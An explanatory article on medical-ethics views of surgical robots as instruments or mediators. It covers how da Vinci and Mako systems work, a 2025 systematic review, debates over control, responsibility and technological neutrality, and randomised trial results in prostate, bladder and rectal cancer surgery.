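# Surgical robots as instruments or as mediators: two views in medical ethics

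## What is a surgical robot, and why do ethicists describe it in two ways?

In robot-assisted surgery, a computer-controlled machine sits between the surgeon and the patient and moves or guides the instruments. Commercial systems appeared in the 1990s. Surgeons use most of these systems for keyhole operations, in which they work through small cuts with a camera and long, thin instruments. Common examples are prostate removal, hysterectomy, hernia repair and bowel surgery. Other machines help surgeons cut bone for artificial hips and knees.

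Medical ethicists describe surgical robots in two ways. On the instrumental view, the robot is a means to the surgeon's ends, and the ethical task is to judge its benefits and harms. On the relational view, the robot changes the relations between surgeon, team, machine and patient, and these changes need ethical judgement of their own. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025) drew this contrast in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a systematic review of the ethical literature. Some of the disagreement between the two views depends on small technical facts, such as what happens to a hand movement between the surgeon's fingers and the patient's tissue.

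### An operation on a da Vinci

The most common surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive. It is a telemanipulator, a robot that reproduces at the patient's side the movements a surgeon makes at a separate console. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, lists the usual parts of such a system in its guide *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*: the console, a bedside cart with three or four hinged arms, and a second cart for supporting equipment such as the camera's light source.

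To remove a prostate with a surgical robot, for example, the team makes several cuts about a centimetre long in the sleeping patient, pumps carbon dioxide into the abdomen to make room, and slides a metal tube through each cut. They then roll the bedside cart up to the table and attach an arm to each tube. One arm carries the endoscope, a rod with two lenses that give a three-dimensional picture. The others carry forceps, scissors and similar tools. Each arm pivots around the point where its tube passes through the body wall, which keeps the tube from dragging on the cut.

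The surgeon then sits at the console, usually a few metres away in the same room, looks into a viewer at the magnified picture, and puts thumb and finger into loops on two hand controllers. Pedals switch between instruments, move the camera and turn on the current that cuts or seals tissue. The instruments stop if the surgeon looks up from the viewer.

A bedside assistant, often a trainee surgeon or a specialist nurse, stays with the patient and stands in sterile clothing beside the robot's arms. The assistant swaps instruments, passes needles in and out through an extra tube, sucks away blood, holds tissue aside and cleans the lens. If the patient bleeds badly, the assistant is the nearest person who can help, and the team may have to detach the arms before the surgeon can open the abdomen.

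Between the surgeon's hand and the instrument's tip, the system does several things in quick succession:

- Sensors in the controllers measure the position and angle of the surgeon's hands many times a second.
- Software converts the movement to the camera's point of view, so that a hand moving left produces a tip moving left on the screen, whichever way the arm is standing.
- It scales the movement down. At a setting of three to one, three centimetres of hand movement become one centimetre at the tip.
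- It filters out tremor. A trembling hand shakes fast, at something like ten cycles a second, and deliberate movements are slower, so the software can remove much of the first and keep the second.
- Motors in the arm pull thin cables that run to a jointed "wrist" just behind the tip. The wrist bends in ways that an ordinary straight keyhole instrument cannot.

Scaling depends partly on the surgeon's preference. *da Vinci Xi Surgical System, da Vinci X Surgical System*, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics' summary of an FDA filing, describes online accounts that store each surgeon's preferred scaling, along with settings for vision, posture and energy, for use on more than one machine.

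Another function, clutching, temporarily disconnects the controllers from the instruments. When the surgeon's hands drift into an awkward position or reach the edge of their workspace, the surgeon presses a pedal. The instruments then hold still while the surgeon moves both hands back to a comfortable position before reconnecting. This is like lifting a computer mouse and putting it down in the middle of the desk.

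The robot sends back an excellent picture, but on most da Vinci models the surgeon feels almost nothing of the tissue and judges the pull on a thread by watching the tissue stretch. Engineers use "haptic feedback" for signals that let the surgeon feel force or texture through the controls, and "force feedback" for the part that conveys push and pull. The da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in March 2024, can provide force feedback through special instruments, but these have been slow to spread. According to Intuitive's filing for the quarter ending June 2026, the FDA cleared updated versions in March 2026, and the company expected them to become broadly available as production rose. The machine's European certificate of July 2025 does not cover force feedback.

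With Mako, Stryker's system for replacing hips and knees, the surgeon holds the cutting tool directly instead of working from a remote console. The tool is attached to a robotic arm. Before the operation, the surgeon plans the cuts on a scan of the patient's bones, and during the operation a camera tracks markers fixed to those bones. The arm moves freely with the surgeon's hand inside the planned area but resists at the boundary. A da Vinci, by contrast, passes on the surgeon's movements anywhere within the reach of its arms.

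### How common the machines are

Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 installed da Vinci systems at the end of June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, bringing the total to over 20 million patients, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). They performed about 1,737,000 more in the first half of 2026, including 1,081,000 in the United States. Bannon (2026) reported in *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the rate had passed 10,000 operations a day by the autumn.

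All of these figures come from the maker, Intuitive, which estimates the number of operations largely from data collected from its machines, nearly all of which are online. Still, the growth is large enough that numbers in the ethical literature go out of date quickly. Haltaufderheide and colleagues, writing in 2025 but relying on a 2022 article, gave roughly 6,000 machines and 8.5 million operations.

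### Is it a robot at all?

When the FDA, the American regulator, cleared a new device of this type for adult patients, it wrote that the device "is not actually a robot". In a 2015 discussion paper, available through FDAnews, the agency reasoned that a robot performs its tasks with some autonomy, and that no device then on the market performed keyhole surgery autonomously. It therefore preferred the term "robotically-assisted devices". Usage has not been consistent, however. In the clearance documents for the da Vinci 5, which Innolitics republished, the word "Robot" appears in brackets after "Patient Side Cart".

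Haltaufderheide and colleagues use a broader definition in their review. They count as a surgical robot any electrical system that processes information and uses programmable moving parts to help place instruments inside a patient. This includes both a da Vinci and a Mako, but excludes purely mechanical manipulators and navigation software with no physical parts of its own. They also adopt an older definition of robot-assisted surgery, in which the device "assumes some degree of control heretofore reserved for the surgeon". That clause is hard to reconcile with the FDA's position that control stays with the surgeon. So the two ways of describing the machine already appear in its definitions, before anyone raises an ethical question.

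### The scale of autonomy

Much of the argument depends on how far a device acts by itself. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose definition the review adopts, defines functional autonomy as the degree to which a device can represent its surroundings and choose its own way to reach a set goal. This is a technical capacity and implies no moral standing. In *Medical robotics* (2017), Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues divided autonomy into six levels, which are now a common measure in the field.

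| Level | Who does what | Surgical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | A telemanipulator that reproduces the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control; the robot guides or limits the movement | Mako's arm, resisting at the edge of the planned cut |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and watches; the robot carries it out | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
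| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates plans; the surgeon chooses or approves one | In pig experiments from 2022, a robot planned the stitches for joining two ends of bowel and an operator picked the plan |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | A machine in the position of a trainee who operates under a senior surgeon's eye |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A machine that performs a whole operation alone |

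The step from level 1 to level 2 probably matters most for responsibility, because the surgeon's job changes. Up to level 1, the surgeon steers the whole time, but from level 2 the surgeon gives an instruction and then monitors the robot. Yang and colleagues regarded level 5 as science fiction when they wrote.

They also put motion scaling at level 0, reasoning that the scaled-down movement is still the one the surgeon wants. This is reasonable but not neutral, because it treats the machine as contributing nothing whenever its movement matches the surgeon's intention. Someone who cared more about what the surgeon sees and feels might judge the machine's contribution differently.

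### What ethicists bring to the machine

Medical ethics already had a standard vocabulary when these systems arrived. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), and clinicians still learn them. Respect for autonomy requires clinicians to let patients make informed decisions about their own care. Beneficence requires them to act for the patient's good. Non-maleficence requires them to avoid causing harm. Justice requires a fair distribution of care and of its costs. (The autonomy in the first principle belongs to the patient and is something to protect. It has nothing to do with the autonomy of a device.)

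These four principles apply most easily to what happens to a patient. If a robot changes how a surgeon and an assistant talk to each other, that change does not clearly fall under any of them unless it ends up helping or hurting someone. The relational and instrumental views differ in large part over whether such a change deserves attention before it affects anyone in that way.

### The 2025 review

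Haltaufderheide and colleagues wanted to know which ethical issues existing robot-assisted surgery raises, and how writers connect those issues to the technology. In January 2023 they searched eight databases covering medicine, philosophy and engineering. They found 1,723 records, or 955 after removing duplicates. Two team members independently screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 160 texts to read in full, and the review included 66 of them. These were published between 2000 and 2022. Forty-five appeared in medical outlets, ten in ethics and related fields, eight in technical outlets and two in the social and behavioural sciences.

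The review rated only 21 of the 66 as higher quality, meaning peer-reviewed and substantial enough to analyse. It gave these more weight in the synthesis and used the other 45 mainly to check whether anything was missing. Much of the literature consists of editorials, letters and opinion pieces, so a position's popularity in it is weak evidence that anyone has argued for it carefully.

The analysis produced seven themes. The first is benefit and harm, mostly to patients but also to surgeons, who may tire less at a console. Another is responsibility and control, which covers who answers for an injury and how much command over the machine a person needs to answer for it. Writers also discuss the relationship between professional and patient, where the main worry is distance between them. In training, the main worry is the learning curve, which is the number of operations a surgeon needs to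 become competent in a procedure.

The remaining three concern the institutions surrounding surgery. Translational questions (the paper's term) are about when a hospital may introduce a new procedure. Surgical innovation is in a grey zone between small adjustments, which need no permission, and research, which does. Waiting for good data protects patients from an unproven technique but may deprive them of a useful one. The Collingridge dilemma, a general problem in technology policy, also applies. A technology is easiest to shape early, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear it may be too entrenched to change.

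The sixth theme is money. A hospital that has bought an expensive machine has a reason to use it often, and may pressure its surgeons to do so. Some writers also worry about advertising aimed at patients and about one manufacturer's near-monopoly. The review found too little research in its sources to tell whether surgeons really face this pressure.

The last theme, justice, depends heavily on the first. The surgeon Peter Angelos argued that a hospital may fairly offer the robot to patients who pay extra if it gives them no additional benefit, but that doing so is unjust if the robot does benefit them more. Oddly, this makes the practice easiest to defend when patients get the least for their money. Geography also matters to justice. Some writers hope that surgeons operating from a distance could serve remote places, but Hutchison and colleagues reply that the machines may cover their costs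 only in densely populated areas, where surgeons can operate often enough.

Most of the publications address only one of the main issues, so they offer little help when two issues conflict. Haltaufderheide and colleagues suggest connecting the issues through the surgical ethos, the professional standard under which surgeons may hold authority over a patient only while they remain skilled and trustworthy. Robots make that standard harder to meet because surgeons now need enough practice with the robot to use it well, and enough without it to take over if it fails.

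### The two views

In the preprint of their review, Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024) listed two research questions, and the second was how the literature frames robot-assisted surgery. The contrast between the two views therefore didn't come from the coding alone. The published version merges the second question into a broader aim. The researchers saw the difference when they compared the language of papers about responsibility with the language of papers about relations in the operating room.

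On the instrumental view, a surgical robot is a tool that translates the surgeon's hand movements into instrument movements as the surgeon intends. Writers who hold this view speak of "master–slave" systems and enhanced tools. They treat human and machine as clearly separate, with the surgeon setting the goals and rules and the machine carrying them out. Since the surgeon remains fully in control, the surgeon remains responsible, and these writers see few ethical questions beyond those already raised by open or ordinary keyhole surgery. The remaining question is mostly how to weigh better care against whatever the patient loses through the means used to provide it.

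The relational view starts from the robot's position between surgeon and patient. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report that its adherents call the robot a "mediator" or a "new player" because it changes what the surgeon can perceive and do, as well as carrying out instructions. Their examples include tremor suppression, limits on the path an instrument may take, and preprogrammed movements. Adherents of both views agree on what the tremor filter does, but they interpret it differently. On the instrumental view, it gives surgeons the movement they meant to make, much as Yang and colleagues reasoned about scaling. On the relational view, it is evidence that the machine transforms human action. The review also gives a weaker example, that the da Vinci provides surgeons with haptic feedback, which was barely true of the models in use when the 66 publications appeared. A defender of the relational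 view could reply that losing the sense of touch also changes the surgeon's contact with the patient, which seems right but is a different argument.

It is unclear how deep the division is. Haltaufderheide and colleagues don't count how many publications take each side, and they treat the two views as complementary. Topic may explain part of the pattern, since someone writing about liability will ask who was in charge, while someone writing about teamwork will describe interaction. The same person could do both without contradiction.

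The review has several limits. It contains very few non-English or non-Western publications, although it did not exclude any language, so ideas about surgery and care from elsewhere may be missing. The search ended in January 2023, more than a year before the FDA cleared the da Vinci 5. The sample search string also required a word such as "ethics" or "moral", so it could easily have missed a fieldwork study of a surgical team adapting to a robot that used no such word. Omissions of this kind would underrepresent the relational view more than the instrumental one. The reviewers planned to sort devices by Yang's levels of autonomy but couldn't, because many publications were vague about the technology or moved between present and future machines. They instead used indirect signs, such as whether a text named a device or described a real case, and in doubtful cases asked whether the features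 would fall within levels 0 to 2. They left out publications that dealt only with hypothetical machines, including fully autonomous ones. The literature they mapped is therefore mostly about robots that do little by themselves, which the instrumental view fits best.

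## What does it mean to call a surgical robot an instrument?

Calling a surgical robot an instrument sounds like a single claim, but people who do so usually mean four things:

- The robot is passive. It passes on the surgeon's movements and adds nothing of its own.
- The surgeon is in control. The surgeon decides what the operation is for and how to do it, and commands the machine throughout.
- The surgeon is responsible for what happens, as in any other operation.
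- Ethics need only weigh benefits against harms. Once someone has done that, the robot raises no further moral question.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues describe these claims as one perspective, but they are of different kinds. Passivity is an engineering claim, which anyone with the right sensors could check by comparing the surgeon's hand movements with those of the instrument's tip. Control depends on both the engineering and the surgeon's skill. Responsibility is a moral claim about a person. The weighing claim is about ethics in general rather than how a robot works.

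### Which claims depend on which

The usual argument is that the robot adds nothing, so the surgeon controls everything and is therefore responsible for everything. Both inferences need extra premises.

A passive tool can still be out of control. A telemanipulator that reproduced every movement exactly, but half a second late, would be passive and dangerous. The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper for a public workshop, warns that even a small delay between the surgeon's action and the movement of the instrument's tip can affect the surgeon's ability to complete a task. Control doesn't require passivity either. Anti-lock brakes release and grip many times a second without instruction from the driver, yet the driver is still in control of stopping the car because they know roughly what the brakes will do.

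Surgeons' control over the robot is a good reason to hold them responsible for what they do with it. It doesn't show that they are responsible for everything that goes wrong, or that nobody else is. For example, a cable may snap, or a hospital may let someone operate after too little practice. The FDA does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training, and says that manufacturers, doctors and hospitals are responsible for developing it.

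Responsibility can also extend further than control. Couto (2024), in *Comment on "Ethical and legal considerations of the use of robotic surgery in Brazil"*, points out that the leader of a surgical team traditionally carries the main responsibility for every stage, including work done by others. Couto, who writes from the legal department of the Brazilian College of Surgeons, argues that surgeons supervise the team differently when the robot stops each time they look up. The feature that keeps the instruments under the surgeon's control may therefore make it harder to control what happens in the rest of the room.

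The weighing claim doesn't follow from the other three. Haltaufderheide and colleagues describe a case from the surgeon Peter Angelos in which the patient would do equally well with or without the robot, and only the surgeon benefits, for example by keeping in practice with the machine. A simple count of benefits and harms would favor the robotic operation. It is still reasonable to ask whether a surgeon may offer an operation for their own benefit, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the robot is passive.

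The weighing claim does not require a robot to be passive either. Doctors judge drugs largely by their benefits and harms, even though a swallowed drug acts in the body with nobody steering it. Regulators could judge a fully automatic surgical machine in the same way, by counting deaths and complications. The weighing claim is therefore consistent with what critics of the instrumental view often point out, that robots alter the surgeon's movements. To reject the claim, critics need to show that something besides benefit and harm matters, or that the usual measures leave something out. Haltaufderheide and colleagues argue the latter, objecting that the instrumental view misses effects that are hard to express as health outcomes.

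### Surgeons, makers and regulators

Few people hold all four claims in their strong form. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite two publications in particular for the view that robots raise few new questions. In one of them, published in *Robotic Surgery*, Siqueira-Batista, Souza and colleagues (2016) briefly review 17 articles and conclude that responsibility for recommending and performing an operation "does not differ in substance" when a robot is involved. In support, they quote the Brazilian code of medical ethics, which forbids doctors to disown a procedure they recommended or took part in, even if several doctors treated the patient. The code also forbids them to blame their failures on others without proof.

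This argument rests on the doctor's role, so it would apply equally to a robot that did far more than a da Vinci. It doesn't require the robot to be passive in the strong sense, and Siqueira-Batista and colleagues don't say it is. They write that even passively controlled devices increase or reduce the strength and range of a movement, making otherwise impossible actions possible. They also treat ethics as more than weighing, since they include respect for the patient's self-determination and the ethics of care among the grounds for a doctor's responsibility. The ethics of care is an approach centred on attention to particular people and relationships.

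The other publication is a 2013 editorial by the urologist Jay Smith. According to his colleague Roger Kirby, in *Surgeon Responsibility*, Smith asked who decides that a surgeon is skilled enough to operate on a patient, when a professional certificate does not prove competence in a particular procedure. Kirby's answer was the surgeon's conscience, because no oversight body can truly know how good a surgeon is at a given operation. He repeated a comparison between learning the robot and learning to fly a helicopter, which takes at least 40 hours with an instructor. These points concern the surgeon's competence and do not address whether the robot is passive.

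One reader who commented on Kirby's article went further, calling the robot "an expensive operative tool" and concluding that the relationship with the patient "is in no way changed". That doesn't follow, because a telephone is also a tool, and a consultation by telephone differs from one in person. Another commenter, discussing results from the first 1,000 robotic prostate removals, wrote that nearly half the problems happened outside the console and that surgeons should think about the responsibility of the whole team. This is one surgeon's impression, but if it is roughly right, command of the instruments addresses only about half of what can go wrong.

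Intuitive's formal name for the da Vinci Xi in its US clearance is the "Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instrument Control System", and the system's stated purpose is "to assist in the accurate control of" the company's instruments. The word "robot" does not appear in the statement of intended use.

The FDA refuses to call these devices robots on the grounds that they can't operate unless a person directly controls them, a reason still on its website in April 2026. It gave the same reason when it cleared Senhance, a competing system. The FDA is making the control claim but not the passivity claim, since a machine could filter, scale and block a surgeon's movements and still be unable to operate without a person.

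Describing the robot as a tool has affected how much evidence makers must provide. In the United States, a maker can bring a moderate-risk device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA first compared surgical robots with devices that hold a keyhole camera in place, and put them in the category "Endoscope and accessories". It considered them surgical tools, so makers had to show that the machines could perform tasks such as grasping, cutting and holding back tissue, and stopping bleeding. Makers tested representative tasks or procedures and usually did not have to test every operation in a specialty.

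Cancer surgery showed that two parties who both call the robot a tool can still disagree about how much proof it needs. The FDA had cleared robots for operations that cancer patients often have, such as prostate removal, on the basis of 30 days of follow-up. It had never authorised one specifically to treat or prevent cancer, and it warned about this in 2019 and 2021. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (2021) objected that the agency should not treat the devices as if they promised a specific therapeutic benefit, any more than it would manual surgical tools. On that reasoning, a tool has to cut well, and how long the patient lives is a question about the surgery. The FDA holds that a new tool can come with a different operation. Robotic mastectomy, for example, differs from the conventional operation, and nobody has established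 how the difference affects survival or recurrence.

The FDA's 2015 paper also describes the device as part of a "larger sociotechnical system" of people, organisations, procedures and other equipment. A skilled surgeon may get a bad result because the machine works poorly, or because the staff around it make mistakes even though it works as designed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the surgeon controls everything.

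### Masters and slaves

Older descriptions of surgical robots use the harsher terms "master" and "slave." In Intuitive's Monarch system of 1997, a forerunner of the da Vinci, the surgeon moved a "Master" manipulator, and three "Slave" manipulators held the camera and instruments. Engineers had used the same terms for remote-handling arms in nuclear laboratories well before writers on surgical ethics took them up.

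The terms "master" and "slave" fit the instrumental view closely. They describe one part that commands and another that obeys and has no purposes of its own. Real slaves did have purposes of their own, and the term's history is one reason many engineers now say "leader" and "follower". Even "robot", which the FDA avoids because it suggests autonomy, comes from a Czech word that Siqueira-Batista and colleagues translate as "servant" or "worker".

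This vocabulary is good evidence of how designers thought about the flow of commands, but weaker evidence of an ethical position. An engineer may call an arm a slave only because it follows another arm's position, and have no opinion about who should be held responsible for an injury.

### Means, ends and neutrality

Martin Heidegger gave the classic account of the instrumental view in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), although he wanted to get beyond it. He began with two everyday views of technology, as a means to an end and as a human activity. He thought they belong together because people set ends and find means to them, and he called the result the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology.

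Heidegger called this definition "uncannily correct", since it covers a jet aircraft or a power plant as well as a craftsman's tools. He also saw why people who accept it care so much about control. If technology is a means, everything depends on handling it properly, and people want more urgently to master it as it threatens to escape their control.

Heidegger objected that a correct statement can pick out something real about a thing without showing what the thing essentially is. To find out what a means is, he applied the ancient doctrine of four causes to a silver chalice. The chalice owes its existence to the silver, the form of a chalice, the religious rite it serves, and the silversmith who brings these together. He thought modern people notice mainly the maker producing an effect. Heidegger concluded that all four together bring something into view, and that technology is therefore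 a way of "revealing", in which things show up for people. In his account, modern technology makes things show up as supplies. The Rhine appears as a source of water power when it has a hydroelectric plant on it, but it did not when people only built a wooden bridge across it. Later in the essay he calls the merely instrumental definition untenable in principle, so the usual summary of his view, "correct but incomplete", slightly understates his objection.

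None of this helps a hospital tell a good surgical robot from a bad one, but it allows that a robot can be a means to the surgeon's ends and also change how the patient's body appears to the surgeon. Someone who accepts this can keep the claims about control and responsibility, but will find it harder to say that weighing benefits and harms is enough.

A more recent dispute is about whether tools can contain values. According to the value-neutrality thesis, only the uses of a technology are good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this thesis in a 2014 chapter whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs Pitt's argument in two premises: if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values empirically, and we can't. The conclusion is that artefacts contain no values, or contain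 them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's main example was a set of road bridges on Long Island. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses built them too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt argued that even if it is true, nobody can find the racism in the bridge. The drawings show the bridge's height as one more dimension, like the depth of the roadbed, and the finished bridge is bricks and stones.

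Miller replies that values in artefacts often work because people don't notice them. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about it. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that carries the value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes earlier gave the example of a sea dike, whose function of keeping out floods is hardly distinguishable from the value of safety.

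Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that Pitt is wrong but finds Miller's criticism unconvincing. Heyndels thinks Pitt's mistake is to describe artefacts in purely physical terms. We can't describe bricks and stones as a bridge without mentioning what someone built them to do. Historians and sociologists routinely investigate purposes and functions, so they can also investigate the values that come with them. The same applies to unintended effects, as when a Hewlett-Packard camera in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

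Other critics focus on how technologies affect people's choices. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, discusses David Morrow's argument that technologies are not always neutral because they change the costs of options. An expensive robot that a hospital has already bought seems a fair example. Peter-Paul Verbeek (2014), in *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, a chapter in the same volume as Pitt's, argues that technologies help shape moral decisions without being moral agents. Miller is sympathetic but worries about relying on descriptions of experience. Verbeek had written that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman, but Miller, who carried a rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, says it felt like a heavy broomstick.

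This dispute matters less for surgical robots than one might expect. The da Vinci probably embodies a value by Miller's test, because the sensor that stops the instruments when the surgeon looks up has no obvious purpose other than safety. A defender of the instrumental view can accept this, since a sea dike also embodies safety and is plainly a means to an end. None of the four claims is that instruments are neutral, and both Heyndels and Verbeek deny that their views absolve people of responsibility.

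### What the instrumental view does well

Treating the robot as an instrument leads to specific advice for surgeons. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report that Wightman and colleagues judge a robotic system primarily by whether it benefits the patient, and require that it add no harm or risk to the procedure. Among other duties, surgeons must therefore know the robot's particular problems and be ready to take over if it fails. The FDA also encourages patients to ask about their surgeon's training and experience with the device, which is good advice because the surgeon is the one operating.

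Evidence can also count against the instrument view's conclusions. If the robot is a means to better care, trials can show whether care improves. The FDA's 2015 paper noted that the technical benefits were definable, but that opinions differed on whether they consistently led to better outcomes than ordinary keyhole surgery. A surgeon who praises the tremor filter has therefore not yet given the patient a reason to choose the robot.

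Another advantage is that one person has to answer to the patient. Verbeek says his audiences often worry that blaming things would give people "a comfortable place to hide". He thinks they misunderstand his position, but the worry is sensible in an operating room, where several people and a complicated machine may all have contributed to an injury.

Calling the robot a tool also makes clear to patients that a surgeon is operating, whereas "robotic surgery" can suggest a machine working by itself. M. M. Lirici asked in the title of a 2022 editorial whether the phrase was "a misleading definition of laparoscopy with remote control of mechatronic instrumentation". But "tool" can mislead too, if patients take it to mean that a surgeon who has done hundreds of ordinary keyhole operations will be just as good on their first day with the robot.

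### Does a tremor filter make the robot more than a tool?

The passivity claim is the weakest of the four. When the software removes a tremor, the movement that reaches the tissue differs from the one the hand made. Del Fabbro and Muller (2021), in *Skills, Scalpels and Robots*, give the example of stitching a major blood vessel with a one-millimetre needle, where trembling makes a good stitch harder. With the filter, a surgeon may manage a stitch that their bare hand could not. The Mako arm intervenes more drastically by pushing back when the surgeon tries to cut outside the planned area.

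Defenders of the instrumental view can reply that a filter is still a tool if its user chose it. A photographer who switches on image stabilisation still takes the picture. The Mako's boundary comes from the surgeon's own plan, so when the arm resists, it is applying a limit the surgeon set earlier, much as a carpenter limits a saw's path by clamping a guide to it.

This is a good reply, but surgeons choose some of these functions more than others. They can set the motion scaling, but engineers decide which movements count as tremor, and the hospital usually buys the machine. Still, surgeons don't choose the steel in their scalpels either, so something can be a tool even if its user didn't choose every feature. A better standard is probably whether the surgeon knows what the function does, can predict its effects and can stop if something looks wrong, which tremor filtering easily meets.

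Del Fabbro and Muller, a philosopher and a transplant surgeon, argue that even a scalpel is not passive, because tools and their users always influence each other. Open surgery needs a simple scalpel, while keyhole surgery needs a camera, access tubes and graspers, and each demands different skills. The robot changes the work again, and makes conventional stitching harder because the surgeon can't feel the tissue. Yet they also think the basic interaction between surgeon and tool has not changed since surgeons used stone blades.

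If they are right, the tremor objection would mean that no surgeon has ever used a passive tool, so passivity can't be what makes something an instrument. Defenders of the instrumental view could then drop the claim about passivity and keep the other three. But they could no longer argue that the robot, being only a tool, leaves the surgeon's work unchanged.

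## What does weighing benefits against harms show, and what can it not measure?

The instrumental view treats a surgical robot as a means to better care, so the obvious test is to compare patients who had a robotic operation with similar patients who didn't. Randomised trials provide the best evidence because they assign patients to operations at random, and some of their results count against using the robot.

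The result of weighing a surgical robot's benefits against its harms depends on which kind of surgery it is compared with. Some trials compare it with open surgery, done through one long cut, and others with laparoscopy, keyhole surgery in which the surgeon holds the instruments directly. Rychlik, Bedyńska and Querleu (2025), in *Correspondence on "Robotic radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer"*, objected to a review that credited robotic hysterectomy with less bleeding, shorter stays and fewer complications. They accepted these benefits in comparison with open surgery, but not with laparoscopy. The only randomised trial they knew of that compared robotic surgery with laparoscopy in gynaecological cancer, ROBOGYN-1004, did not show that the robot reduced severe complications.

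### Prostate and bladder cancer

In *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*, Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues (2016) reported the first randomised comparison of robotic and open prostate removal. They enrolled 326 men at one Brisbane hospital between 2010 and 2014 and assigned half to each operation. Prostate removal often damages bladder control and erections, so the main outcomes included questionnaire scores for both, with higher scores meaning better function.

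After 12 weeks, the urinary scores were 83.8 with open surgery and 82.5 with robotic surgery, and the sexual scores were 35.0 and 38.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. Adverse events during the operation occurred in 2% of men in the robotic group and 8% in the open group. Pathologists found cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in 15% of the robotic group and 10% of the open group. Chance could explain that difference, but the result was too uncertain for the researchers to call the methods equal.

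Coughlin, Yaxley and colleagues (2018) published the two-year results. By then the functional scores were almost identical. Blood tests suggested that the cancer had returned in four men in the robotic group and 13 in the open group. The researchers advised caution in interpreting this difference because they had not standardised care after the operation and some men had received further cancer treatment. They attributed the robot's benefits largely to its smaller cuts.

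In the first report, Yaxley and colleagues encouraged patients to choose an experienced surgeon they trusted "rather than a specific surgical approach". BJU International, a urology journal, pointed out on its website that Yaxley did all the open operations and Coughlin all the robotic ones. The trial therefore compared two surgeons as well as two methods, and no analysis of its data can separate the effect of the surgeon from the effect of the method.

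Pooling more studies adds many patients but few randomised comparisons. *Comparative functional, perioperative and oncological outcomes of robot-assisted and open radical prostatectomy* (Suartz, Costa and colleagues, 2026) combined 27 studies with 38,530 patients. On average, robotic patients lost 577 millilitres less blood and left hospital 1.4 days sooner, although their operations took almost an hour longer. They also needed fewer transfusions and had fewer complications. The pool included only two randomised trials, the one in Brisbane and one in São Paulo. In the São Paulo trial (Nahas and colleagues, 2024), bladder control returned faster with the robot, but transfusions, complications and erectile function did not differ significantly. Some of the pooled advantage may therefore come from differences in which men had robotic surgery and where they had it.

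Suartz and colleagues also excluded one study because it had not required the robotic surgeon to have previous experience. All the other studies had used experienced surgeons, so including it would have made the comparison less clear. This is reasonable if the question is what the robot can do when an experienced surgeon operates it. But a patient is more likely to want to know what it will do with the surgeons available, and the excluded study was the only one that might have helped answer that.

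More randomised trials of this kind may be hard to run. Moretti and Reis (2024), in *Robotic versus open radical Prostatectomy*, noted that randomisation becomes difficult once robots are widespread in the United States and Europe. A man who can choose robotic surgery nearby has little reason to accept random assignment.

In the British iROC trial, published in 2022, robotic surgery for bladder cancer did slightly better than open surgery. James Catto and colleagues randomly assigned 338 people to one or the other and counted the days each spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days after surgery. The median was 82 days with robotic surgery and 80 with open surgery. Robotic patients had fewer wound problems and blood clots, while deaths and recurrences were similar over about a year and a half. The researchers were unsure how much the two-day difference mattered.

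### Rectal cancer

Surgical robots should be well suited to removing rectal cancers. The surgeon has to free the rectum and the fatty tissue around it in one intact piece, deep in the pelvis and close to the nerves for the bladder and sexual organs. Straight instruments are awkward to use there, especially in men, whose pelvises are narrower.

The ROLARR trial, reported in *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017), tested whether the robot's advantages affected outcomes by assigning 471 patients in ten countries to robotic or laparoscopic surgery. The main outcome was conversion, in which the surgeon abandons keyhole surgery partway through and opens the abdomen. Surgeons converted 12.2% of laparoscopic operations and 8.1% of robotic ones. The 95% confidence interval for this 4.1-point difference ran from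 −1.4 to 9.6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly more conversions with the robot to almost one fewer in every ten operations.

Part of the reason the trial showed no clear advantage for the robot was that ordinary keyhole surgeons had improved. Jayne and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in conversions to open surgery from 25% to 12.5%, but the keyhole group was already at about the level they had hoped the robot would reach. The two groups also did not differ significantly in complications, in cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, or in bladder and sexual function after six months. Two patients in each group died within 30 days.

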